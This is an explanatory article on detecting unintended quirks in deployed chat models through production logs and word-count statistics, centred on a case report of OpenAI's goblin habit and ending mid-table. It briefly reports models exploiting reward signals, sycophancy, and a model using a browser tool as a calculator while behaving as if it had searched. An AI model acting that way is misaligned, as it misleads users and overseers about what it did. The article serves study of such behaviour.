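# Finding unintended habits in deployed language models through log search and telemetry

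## What a quirk is and what a developer can see in its logs

Chat models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn most of their behaviour from examples and scores chosen by the developer, but some of the resulting habits are unintended. Some habits are too small or too rare for testers to notice and show up after release, when millions of people use the model and the developer keeps records of what it wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit, its models' increasing use of goblins in metaphors, which staff traced largely by counting words. Production traffic is a released model's conversations and tool calls with real users. Telemetry is the records and measurements that the developer collects from that traffic.

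### How training produces habits nobody asked for

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o, describes two steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A response that the model generates during training, for scoring or for reuse as training data, is called a rollout.

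Developers weight and combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The withdrawn GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, although nobody had intended to train it that way.

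A model can learn more from a reward than its designer intended because the reward is a single number for a whole response. Suppose a model writes two equally correct answers to a physics question, and the one with a joke about gremlins scores 0.8 while the other scores 0.7. The score doesn't show which part of the answer raised it, so the update makes the whole answer more likely, including the formula, the joke and the word "gremlin". One pair of answers has little effect, but over many thousands, the updates to features unrelated to the score tend to cancel out, while features that accompany high scores, for whatever reason, become more common.

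Length is the best-documented example. Many developers compute rewards with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites many studies in which reward models' scores track the length of a response independently of its content, and in which reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length in the preference data. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), proposes that reducing many kinds of quality to one number loses the subtle ones but keeps crude regularities such as "longer answers tend to be better", and that the model in training then exploits whatever is easiest to manipulate. Tone may work the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes, as a caveat to its own measurements, that reward models may prefer assertive or encouraging wording regardless of accuracy.

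Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can match to recognisable content, during reinforcement learning. Most of the features that grew in step with reward responded to formatting: paragraph breaks, new lines and markers between reasoning steps. The strength of one paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with reward. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because anything that rises steadily during training will correlate with a reward that is also rising, and because putting steps on separate lines may well help a model to reason.

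A habit can also reinforce itself. Developers reuse rollouts as SFT examples, so if the rewarded rollouts contain a pet word, a model trained on them learns to imitate it directly. OpenAI describes this loop in its goblin account. Removing the reward may therefore not remove the habit, because the training data may already contain examples of it.

### What counts as a quirk

A quirk is a recurring behaviour that a model learned in training but that its developer did not intend and the task does not call for. A verbal tic is a quirk in which a word, phrase or sentence pattern recurs with little need. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a tic in much the same way in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of research and public complaints, and warn that a phrase can be frequent without being a tic. Technical terms need repeating, and reassurance may be the right reply to someone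 who has disclosed something painful. Identifying a tic therefore requires a comparison with text written for a similar purpose and audience.

A single instance of a quirk often looks harmless, which is part of why quirks slip through testing. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives the example of "nagging opt-ins". Across eight consecutive turns, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step, and the user eventually told it to stop. One such offer would be ordinary politeness. OpenAI contrasts its goblin quirk with the usual model bug, which shows up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spiking training metric and can be traced to a specific change.

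Whether a behavior meets the condition about the task is a matter of judgement, and borderline cases are hard to decide. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* calls the wordiness of Claude Opus 4.7 a "behavioral quirk", but adds that it makes the model smarter on hard problems. Under the definition above, a long answer could be a quirk on an easy question and good practice on a hard one.

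### Faults, instructions and users

A rise in some odd behaviour may come from a habit the model has learned, but it may also come from a fault in the software that runs the model, a developer's instructions, or users' requests.

On 20 February 2024, a software bug caused ChatGPT to return strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that a model produces text by sampling tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers, according to computed probabilities. An optimisation had introduced the bug into that step. On certain configurations of graphics processors, the low-level code returned incorrect results, so the system chose slightly wrong numbers. Engineers identified the problem within minutes of starting to investigate, and the service was back to normal the next morning. This was a serving fault, an error in the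 code that runs a trained model, and not a result of training.

Gibberish is easy to tell from a habit, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a subtler fault. On 25 August 2025, a misconfiguration on one type of server began occasionally giving high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Anyone who saw this in a log might reasonably have suspected a quirk. But a learned habit is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and should appear wherever those weights run, whereas a serving fault varies with the type of chip, the route through the servers or the date. This corruption affected Claude on Anthropic's own servers but not on the third-party platforms that offered it, which points to a serving fault.

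Instructions leave a different trace in the logs, because a new line in the system prompt can change a great many responses overnight. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, for example to set a personality. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. It removed the line four days later because coding quality had suffered. Word counts from that week would presumably show responses getting shorter and then longer again, with no change to the model's weights. A developer can check whether a line caused a change by removing it, rerunning the same tasks and comparing the results, which is how Anthropic found the damage.

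The same post describes a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Someone looking for tics would search for repetition, but in this case the product software around the model caused it.

A word can also become more common in a model's answers because users are asking about different things. A popular fantasy game could fill a week of answers with relevant mentions of goblins. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list world events, new applications, third-party tools and the seasons among the things that shift what people ask. They also measured how often several kinds of misbehaviour occurred in ChatGPT over time. The rates typically changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes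 were between models. They acknowledge that updates to the system prompt during deployment complicate this comparison. Even so, a before-and-after count around a launch is, on its own, weak evidence that the new model learned anything.

### What a log record may hold

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a published standard for recording calls to a model, illustrates the basic fields of a log, which include the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. In the standard's example, the record contains a user's question about the weather in Paris, the model's call to a tool named "get_weather" with the argument "Paris", and the tool's result, "rainy, 57°F". However, the fields for message text are opt-in, and an operator who leaves them off has no text to search.

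A developer's own records may also hold the model version, the personality the user chose, the user's ratings and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The personality field let OpenAI see that mentions of goblins clustered under one setting. A model's name may not be enough to identify its version. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version altered to repeat itself less, but kept the same name. If a log stored only the name, a developer could see a tic become less common but not that the model had changed.

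Answers, reasoning traces and tool calls need separate counts, because a habit in one of them may be absent from the others. Wu and colleagues point out that a stock opening in a reasoning trace is little guide to the final answer, and that repeating an identical tool call is a different kind of event from repeating a sentence. The clearest case is what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The evidence is in the tool call, since the arithmetic could be correct and a search of final answers would then find nothing odd.

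Pooling a model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers also distorts measurements. A long programming session can contain hundreds of tool calls and only one final answer, so a habit confined to tool calls could dominate a combined count. Adding reasoning tokens, which the user may never see, to answer tokens similarly skews measures of wordiness.

### Text search, prevalence and rate ratio

Text search means finding or counting the responses that contain a given word or pattern. Programmers call it "grep", after the Unix command. The count means little by itself, so developers divide it by the total number of responses to get the prevalence, which is the share of responses in which the behaviour occurs. Quirks are often rare, so developers tend to state prevalence per 100,000 responses. The rate ratio is the prevalence in one group or period divided by the prevalence in another.

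Suppose a developer finds "gremlin" in 24 of 200,000 responses in the week before a launch and in 99 of 300,000 in the week after.

- Prevalence before: 24 ÷ 200,000 × 100,000 = 12 per 100,000
- Prevalence after: 99 ÷ 300,000 × 100,000 = 33 per 100,000
- Rate ratio: 33 ÷ 12 = 2.75

The raw count more than quadrupled, partly because traffic grew. A rate ratio of 2.75 is a rise of 175 percent, the same increase that OpenAI reported for "goblin" after it launched GPT-5.1. A response that contains the word five times still counts once. A habit can be rare even when the ratio is large. In this example, only 33 of every 100,000 responses after the launch contain "gremlin".

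### Gaps in the logs

All of these figures describe the traffic that the developer is able and willing to analyse, which can be much less than everything the model wrote. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their main experiments use only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history, as well as traffic from OpenAI employees and from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. They also exclude the API, through which other companies' software calls the models; Codex, OpenAI's programming tool; and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments.

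Most of these gaps follow from privacy rules. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that the company does not train on data from its business, education and API customers by default, but includes individual accounts unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that the company can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety reasons, so a conversation can exist on a server and still be off limits for this kind of study. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training. If those conversations also reach the people who study quirks, pleased and annoyed users will be overrepresented. Anthropic has said that its privacy controls slowed the search for its 2025 serving faults because they limit engineers' access to conversations,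 particularly those that users have not reported as feedback.

The effect on a prevalence figure is simple to write down. If a share *s* of all responses is visible, then

overall prevalence = *s* × visible prevalence + (1 − *s*) × hidden prevalence

and the hidden term is unknown. Take the 33 gremlins per 100,000 from the example and suppose that half of all traffic is visible. If the hidden half is mostly dry business use, with 3 per 100,000, the overall figure is 18. If the hidden half is full of playful programming sessions, with 90 per 100,000, it is 61.5. Nothing in the visible logs can settle which is right. Rate ratios hold up somewhat better, because a filter that works the same way before and after a launch largely cancels out. They fail when the launch itself moves people across the filter, for instance when heavy users switch from ChatGPT to Codex.

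Williams and colleagues' main sample leaves out employee traffic and Codex traffic. These exclusions can matter, because OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin quirk in GPT-5.5, a later model, while testing it in Codex.

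## A case report: how OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI had already counted mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's production traffic twice before its employees encountered them in GPT-5.5. The first count, in November 2025, did not lead staff to the cause. After the second, which followed the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they traced the goblins to one of the reward signals used in training. OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026. The account covers a single case and was written afterwards from records that outsiders can't inspect, so it matters exactly what staff compared at each step.

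### The check after GPT-5.1

The investigation began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. Staff started checking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to add both words to the check. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

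Luck played a large part in this. The two words got onto the list because one employee had happened to come across them and found them odd enough to mention. It also helped that the habit involved a word that could be searched for. The essay *the goblins are the paperclips*, published the following week, argues that people noticed the habit only because it took the form of a single noun.

OpenAI decided that the prevalence did not look especially alarming. Whether that was a good decision depends on the starting rate, which the company does not state. The comparison was also a plain before-and-after count around a launch, with all the weaknesses of such counts. (Halloween falls shortly before the launch and should, if anything, have put extra goblins into the earlier period, depending on which weeks OpenAI used.)

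OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 and links to a Reddit thread. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* dates the first user sightings to at least a year before OpenAI's explanation, which would be well before GPT-5.1. Reinforcement learning can only reward a word that the model already writes occasionally. A reward may therefore have made the goblins more frequent, but something else must have led the model to mention them initially, and OpenAI does not explain what.

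### The split by personality

With GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger rise. Gizmodo reports that some people complained online that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation". This time, the staff's analysis linked the word to one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, each of which had its own system prompt. In the prompt for that personality, Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin".

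Those two percentages are enough for a rate ratio, even though OpenAI gives no absolute rate. Dividing a group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average
- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34 times the average
- Rate ratio: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Because the published percentages are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 76 to 80. A more serious problem is that OpenAI reports shares of mentions, and a single response can contain several. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins tended to do so more times than other responses that mentioned them, the ratio of prevalences would be lower than 78, though presumably still large.

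OpenAI used the split to argue that the models weren't simply picking up a broad internet trend, since that should have spread goblins more evenly across ChatGPT. The argument seems right, but the ratio still doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and OpenAI accepts that this explains part of the quirk. People who choose the Nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often than other users. To remove both influences, a developer would have to give two models the same questions under the same prompt.

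### Where the 3,881 percent comes from

Press coverage often gave a more dramatic number. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*, for example, reports that goblin mentions in Nerdy responses rose by 3,881.4 percent between December and March. The figure applies only to the Nerdy personality and comes from a bar chart in OpenAI's post that compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 for each personality. In the table below, the first three values come from Northeastern Global News and the rest from Jeremy Laird's article for PC Gamer (2026), which describes the same chart.

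| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.65 |
| Default | +64% | 1.64 |
| Efficient, Professional | slightly down | below 1 |

If the chart compares raw counts and not rates, growth in the number of Nerdy users would inflate the top row. If it compares rates, combining it with the split by personality gives an estimate of the change across ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that the 66.7 percent share describes GPT-5.4's traffic, that each personality kept the same share of responses, and that goblin use everywhere outside Nerdy grew as it did in Default. Then for every 100 goblins under GPT-5.4, there were 66.7 ÷ 39.8 + 33.3 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 22 under GPT-5.2. Under these assumptions, goblins became about four and a half times as common overall,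 compared with about forty times as common within Nerdy.

Under the same assumptions, the earlier rate ratio between Nerdy and everything else was 78 × 1.64 ÷ 39.8, or about 3. Even if the rate in the other responses grew as fast as Friendly's, the earlier ratio was only about 7. So in roughly three months, Nerdy went from somewhat more prone to mention goblins than the other responses to far more prone. The wording of the prompt and the tastes of the people who selected it can't easily account for that, unless one of them changed a great deal. Something in the newer model's training is a more likely cause. OpenAI's staff came to suspect the same thing because goblins seemed to become more common with each release.

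### Comparing rollouts

The staff suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. They used Codex to help compare rollouts from reinforcement learning. Within each task, they compared how each reward signal had scored outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs that contained neither. OpenAI says one signal stood out immediately, the one it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. That signal tended to score outputs with either word higher, with a positive "uplift" in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

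OpenAI does not publish the calculation, but it presumably worked roughly like this. The model writes eight answers to one task, and two mention a gremlin. If those two have an average Nerdy score of 0.74 and the other six average 0.70, the uplift for that task is 0.04. Averaging the uplift over all the tasks in a dataset gives one figure per dataset, and that figure was above zero in 76.2 percent of datasets.

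This comparison is better evidence than anything in the production logs. Both groups of outputs answer the same task, so differences in what users ask about cannot affect the result. The comparison also covers the scores that drive training, not just the resulting behaviour. A search through many reward signals will always find one that correlates best with a given word, but the production traffic had already pointed to the Nerdy personality before anyone looked at the rollouts, so the match is hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

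This evidence still doesn't show that the reward favoured the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably livelier in other ways too, and the Nerdy reward may have favoured that liveliness. Staff could have checked by changing only "goblin" to "problem" in a high-scoring answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction matters less for explaining how the habit grew, because training strengthens whatever accompanies a high score, but it could matter a lot for fixing the habit. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, a developer could filter out every goblin and find another whimsical image taking their place.

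The 76.2 percent is also hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. It could come from as few as 21 datasets, 16 of them positive, and a fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses about once in 75 attempts. With hundreds of datasets, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. OpenAI also does not give the size of the uplift or the weight of the Nerdy reward relative to the others.

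A small uplift could have been enough, because the effects of repeated updates compound. If, for illustration, each round of training made goblins 10 percent more common, they would be about 40 times as common after 39 rounds, roughly the rise in the Nerdy row of the chart. The staff would hardly have noticed the change between consecutive rounds.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in place, yet a third of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from other responses. Staff tested for transfer, in which a behaviour trained under some prompts also appears under others, by tracking how often the words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports that as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by "nearly the same relative proportion" without it. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 100 to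 400 per 100,000, a rate of 5 without it would have risen to about 20. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably emerged through transfer from the Nerdy training.

This mechanism is plausible because a model uses the same weights under every system prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. But the two curves would also rise together if some other part of training was making goblins more common under every prompt. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count the goblins each produces when the Nerdy prompt is absent. OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. It would be expensive on a flagship model, but a short run or a smaller model might have been informative.

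This finding is also in tension with the company's own chart. If goblin mentions had risen by the same proportion everywhere, the ratio between Nerdy and the rest would have stayed the same. In production, Nerdy's mentions grew about fortyfold while Default's grew by 64 percent. The two results may be compatible, because the training curves follow samples from training, while the chart compares two finished models answering real users. Default users may also bring more routine tasks that leave little room for metaphor. But OpenAI doesn't reconcile the results, and "nearly the same relative proportion" doesn't describe what ChatGPT's users saw.

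The change looks more like a gradient across personalities. Goblins rose most steeply in Nerdy, then in Quirky and Cynical, and fell slightly in the two businesslike personalities. This could be because the habit carried over most strongly to styles that resemble the one OpenAI rewarded, or because the rewards for other playful personalities had a milder version of the same bias. OpenAI singles out only the Nerdy reward and gives no uplift figures for the others.

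### The loop through the training data

Transfer within a single training run doesn't explain why the goblins kept returning in new models. For that, OpenAI proposes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts.
4. The developer uses some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
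5. The model that learns from them becomes still more inclined to use the word.

Reusing rollouts as SFT examples could add to the effect of the reward. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that reinforcement learning raises a word from 0.1 percent of rollouts to 1 percent. The developer then keeps the best-scoring rollouts as SFT examples, and because the reward favors the word, 2 percent of them contain it. Before its own reinforcement learning begins, a model trained on these examples learns to imitate text in which the word is twenty times as common as it was originally. The examples may also carry the word into training where the Nerdy reward never applied.

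OpenAI mentions preference data, which developers use to train reward models, as another route. If responses that mentioned goblins often won comparisons, a reward model could learn to score such mentions highly under any prompt.

To look for the loop, staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A keyword count can't show this, so someone, or some model, must have looked at how the word was used. OpenAI does not describe how it decided which uses were legitimate.

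The search shows that the material for the loop was there, but not how much it contributed. OpenAI reports "many" examples without giving a rate, and any large collection of example answers will contain some goblins, because people ask for fairy tales and help with games. A comparison with an older model's SFT data would have shown whether the words had become more common. The loop also depends on the examples coming from rollouts that the Nerdy reward had favoured, and OpenAI does not say that they did.

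### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4. Based on the earlier percentages, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if all Nerdy users had switched to another personality and got goblins at the same rate as other users. OpenAI's chart of weekly average prevalence shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers, and the company attributes the drop to the withdrawal.

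This is the closest the case comes to an experiment on production traffic, since the company made a deliberate change and the rate fell. However, the company changed a product setting and left the reward and the weights it had shaped as they were. The drop is good evidence that Nerdy responses contained many of the goblins, but it isn't evidence about whether the Nerdy reward taught the model to produce them.

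OpenAI also removed the Nerdy reward signal from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet goblins and gremlins were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's non-Nerdy answers. This is the strongest evidence that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, because GPT-5.5 had no such prompt to trigger it. But it doesn't show how the habit reached GPT-5.5, which had creature words in its SFT data and may also have trained under the Nerdy reward.

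When employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a line to the tool's instructions forbidding the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The line appeared twice in the prompt, as Gizmodo notes, in a public file on GitHub. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people found the line and began joking about it before the company had explained anything.

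An instruction of this kind does not change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creatures back, which uses grep to remove every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and then starts Codex with the rest. The instruction is a remedy, but it also makes the logs harder to interpret, because a low count of goblins in Codex after that date could mean either that the model had lost the habit or that it was following the instruction.

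A proper test of the repair would need a model trained from the start without the Nerdy reward and on filtered data. OpenAI says the changes make goblins less likely to appear where they don't belong, but its post contains no measurements from such a model. Even if that model rarely mentioned goblins out of place, there would be some doubt about which change was responsible, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together. OpenAI also says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour and fixing problems at their root, but it doesn't name or describe them.

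### Evidence from outside the company

OpenAI had an interest in presenting this as an amusing, solved mystery, and it published its explanation only after the odd instruction had become public. It also admitted to a mistake, which makes the account somewhat easier to believe. But only OpenAI has the rollouts, reward scores and SFT data needed to check the account. Engadget, Gizmodo and Northeastern Global News all take their figures from the company, so they don't independently confirm them.

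Christoph Riedl, a professor of information systems interviewed by Northeastern Global News, points to fine-tuning in which people give feedback on the quality of responses as the cause. OpenAI instead blames a reward that it designed for one personality, and doesn't mention users' ratings. But its account fits well with Riedl's more general point that a developer may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means, while the model finds a very narrow way to score well on it.

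Some independent evidence suggests that the habit was real. Before OpenAI gave its explanation, Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models, posted a plot of how often creature words appeared in GPT models' answers over time. The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena as saying that the plot confirmed the reports and that its site gave the models no instruction against gremlins. Arena's visitors are not ChatGPT's usual traffic, so the rise can't come only from ChatGPT's settings or the instruction in Codex. The plot doesn't show which reward was responsible.

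*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also reports a test of whether models would mention goblins through OpenAI's API, with ten runs per question for each model. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", it chose "garden" nine times and never chose "goblin". GPT-5.2, which came before the large rise in goblin mentions in production, chose "goblin" eight times out of ten. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The author took this as evidence against the idea that the habit came from training on human feedback, and leaned towards explaining it as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

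After OpenAI published its explanation, a commenter linked to it below the post and said the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to have been right. Alexander had guessed that models trying too hard to write well overuse one or two tricks, and that some of the people rating answers liked goblins and training exaggerated their preference. By OpenAI's account, he was right about the exaggeration, but the company doesn't mention raters who liked goblins.

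The API tests failed mainly because they asked for a single word, which left no room for the metaphors in which OpenAI's staff had found the creatures. Ten runs were also too few to reliably detect a tic. If a tic appeared in one answer in ten, ten runs would miss it about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and they would almost never catch one that appeared in 33 of every 100,000 answers.

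## Counting words: the statistics of text search

Ten runs per question were too few to find the goblins through OpenAI's API. The number of responses needed depends partly on whether anyone already suspects the word. If a colleague has noticed "goblin", the developer has one word to test. Otherwise, the developer can scan the whole vocabulary for words that have become more common, but the results are harder to interpret because some words in a large vocabulary will always become more common by chance.

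### Testing a suspected word

The test compares the word's prevalence before and after a change, usually a launch. Prevalence is *p* = *k* ÷ *n*, where *k* of *n* responses contain the word. Wu and colleagues call this "response incidence" and advise documenting what counts as a match, including how the search treats inflected forms, punctuation and repeated hits. Counting responses instead of occurrences prevents one response that repeats the word many times from distorting the result. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts the documents that contain a word for the same reason.

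To see whether two prevalences differ by more than chance would explain, divide the difference by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the prevalence in both periods combined. In the earlier example, "gremlin" appeared in 24 of 200,000 responses before a launch and 99 of 300,000 after it, which gives *z* ≈ 4.6. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur three or four times in a million. By convention, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would produce 5 percent of the time.

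The developer also needs a good chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call power. For two periods of equal size, the number of responses needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 sets the 5 percent level and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent. Suppose that a word starts at 10 per 100,000 responses and rises by 175 percent, to 27.5. The rise is the one OpenAI reported for "goblin" after GPT-5.1, but the starting rate is invented, so the result is only illustrative:

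*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.000375 ÷ 0.000175² ≈ 96,000 responses per period

In samples of that size, the word would appear in about 10 responses before the launch and 26 after it.

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but one long conversation about a fantasy game can produce many responses containing "goblin". Wu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating uncertainty by conversation. A standard approximation multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses per conversation and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar responses within a conversation are in whether they contain the word. With eight responses per conversation and ρ = 0.3, the developer would need 3.1 times as many responses, or about 300,000 per period.

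### Scanning the whole vocabulary

If a developer tests 100,000 words at the 5 percent level, about 5,000 will appear to have changed even if none has. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for *z* from 1.96 to 5.03, and the sample required in the illustration from 96,000 to about 420,000 responses per period.

So running 100,000 times as many tests requires only 4.4 times as much data. The correction can still change whether a word passes. With a *z* of 4.6, "gremlin" passes easily if someone already suspected it but fails if a scan turned it up. Without a prior suspicion, confirming a word can take several hundred thousand more responses.

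Even 420,000 responses is not many for a product with millions of users. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in Williams and colleagues' study would be enough for both periods. Detecting smaller rises takes far more data (about 16 million responses per period for a rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000 in one suspected word), but few people would mind a quirk that had grown so little. A large developer usually has enough data, so the harder task is deciding what to count and which differences matter.

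Very large samples make the second problem worse. With 100 million responses per period, a word that goes from 1.00 to 1.01 percent of responses has a *z* of about 7, which passes even the corrected threshold, though no user would notice the change. Juzek and Ward (2024) had the same problem in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* when they compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common, including "omicron" and "metaverse".

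Wu and colleagues advise finding patterns in one sample and testing them in another. A developer could split each period's logs at random, scan one half, and test the 50 most promising words in the other. The correction would then cover only 50 tests, which in the running example requires about 209,000 responses per period. Splitting the logs guards against chance findings but not against changes in what users ask, because both halves come from the same traffic.

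### Ranking the results

Someone has to read the list a scan produces, so its order matters. Corpus linguists use the term "keyness" for how characteristic a word is of one body of text compared with another. The obvious measure, the rate ratio, fills the top of the list with rare words. A word that goes from 1 occurrence to 8 ranks above one that goes from 100 to 200, although the first change could easily be due to chance.

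Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable for rare words. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (1993) explained that these tests approximate word counts with a bell curve, which works well only when the expected count is above about 5. In one example, a word's expected count is 0.1 in 100 words of text. The true chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5 percent, but the bell curve gives 0.22 percent, so an appearance seems about forty times less likely than it is. According to Dunning, words rarer than one in 50,000 make up 20 to 30 percent of English news-agency text.

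He proposed the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well the counts fit two separate rates with how well they fit a single shared rate. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a web page from Lancaster University, gives a simple version:

*G*² = 2 × [*a* ln(*a* ÷ *E*₁) + *b* ln(*b* ÷ *E*₂)]

The observed counts are *a* and *b*, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the counts expected if the rate had stayed the same. "Gremlin" appeared in 123 of 500,000 responses overall, so the expected counts are 49.2 and 73.8:

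*G*² = 2 × [24 ln(24 ÷ 49.2) + 99 ln(99 ÷ 73.8)] = 2 × (−17.2 + 29.1) ≈ 23.7

The cut-off for *G*² is 3.8 at the 5 percent level and 6.6 at the 1 percent level. For a scan of 100,000 words, the 5 percent cut-off rises to about 25.3, and "gremlin" again falls just below it. *G*² grows with the sample, so a small change in a very common word can produce a high value. The developer should therefore report the rate ratio alongside *G*².

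Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, took another approach to finding the words that distinguish two groups of speakers, such as the parties in the US Senate. Their method, log-odds with an informative Dirichlet prior, adds to each observed count a number of imagined earlier occurrences, which come from a background body of text. In the version in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), the score for a word is

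δ = ln[(*b* + α) ÷ (*n*₂ + α₀ − *b* − α)] − ln[(*a* + α) ÷ (*n*₁ + α₀ − *a* − α)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples in words, α is the word's count in the background text, and α₀ is the size of that text. Dividing δ by its standard error, approximately √[1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α)], gives a *z*-score for ranking. The table applies this to two invented words in samples of 10 million words each, with the two samples combined as the background.

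| | Before | After | Raw ratio | Counts with prior | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 and 17 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
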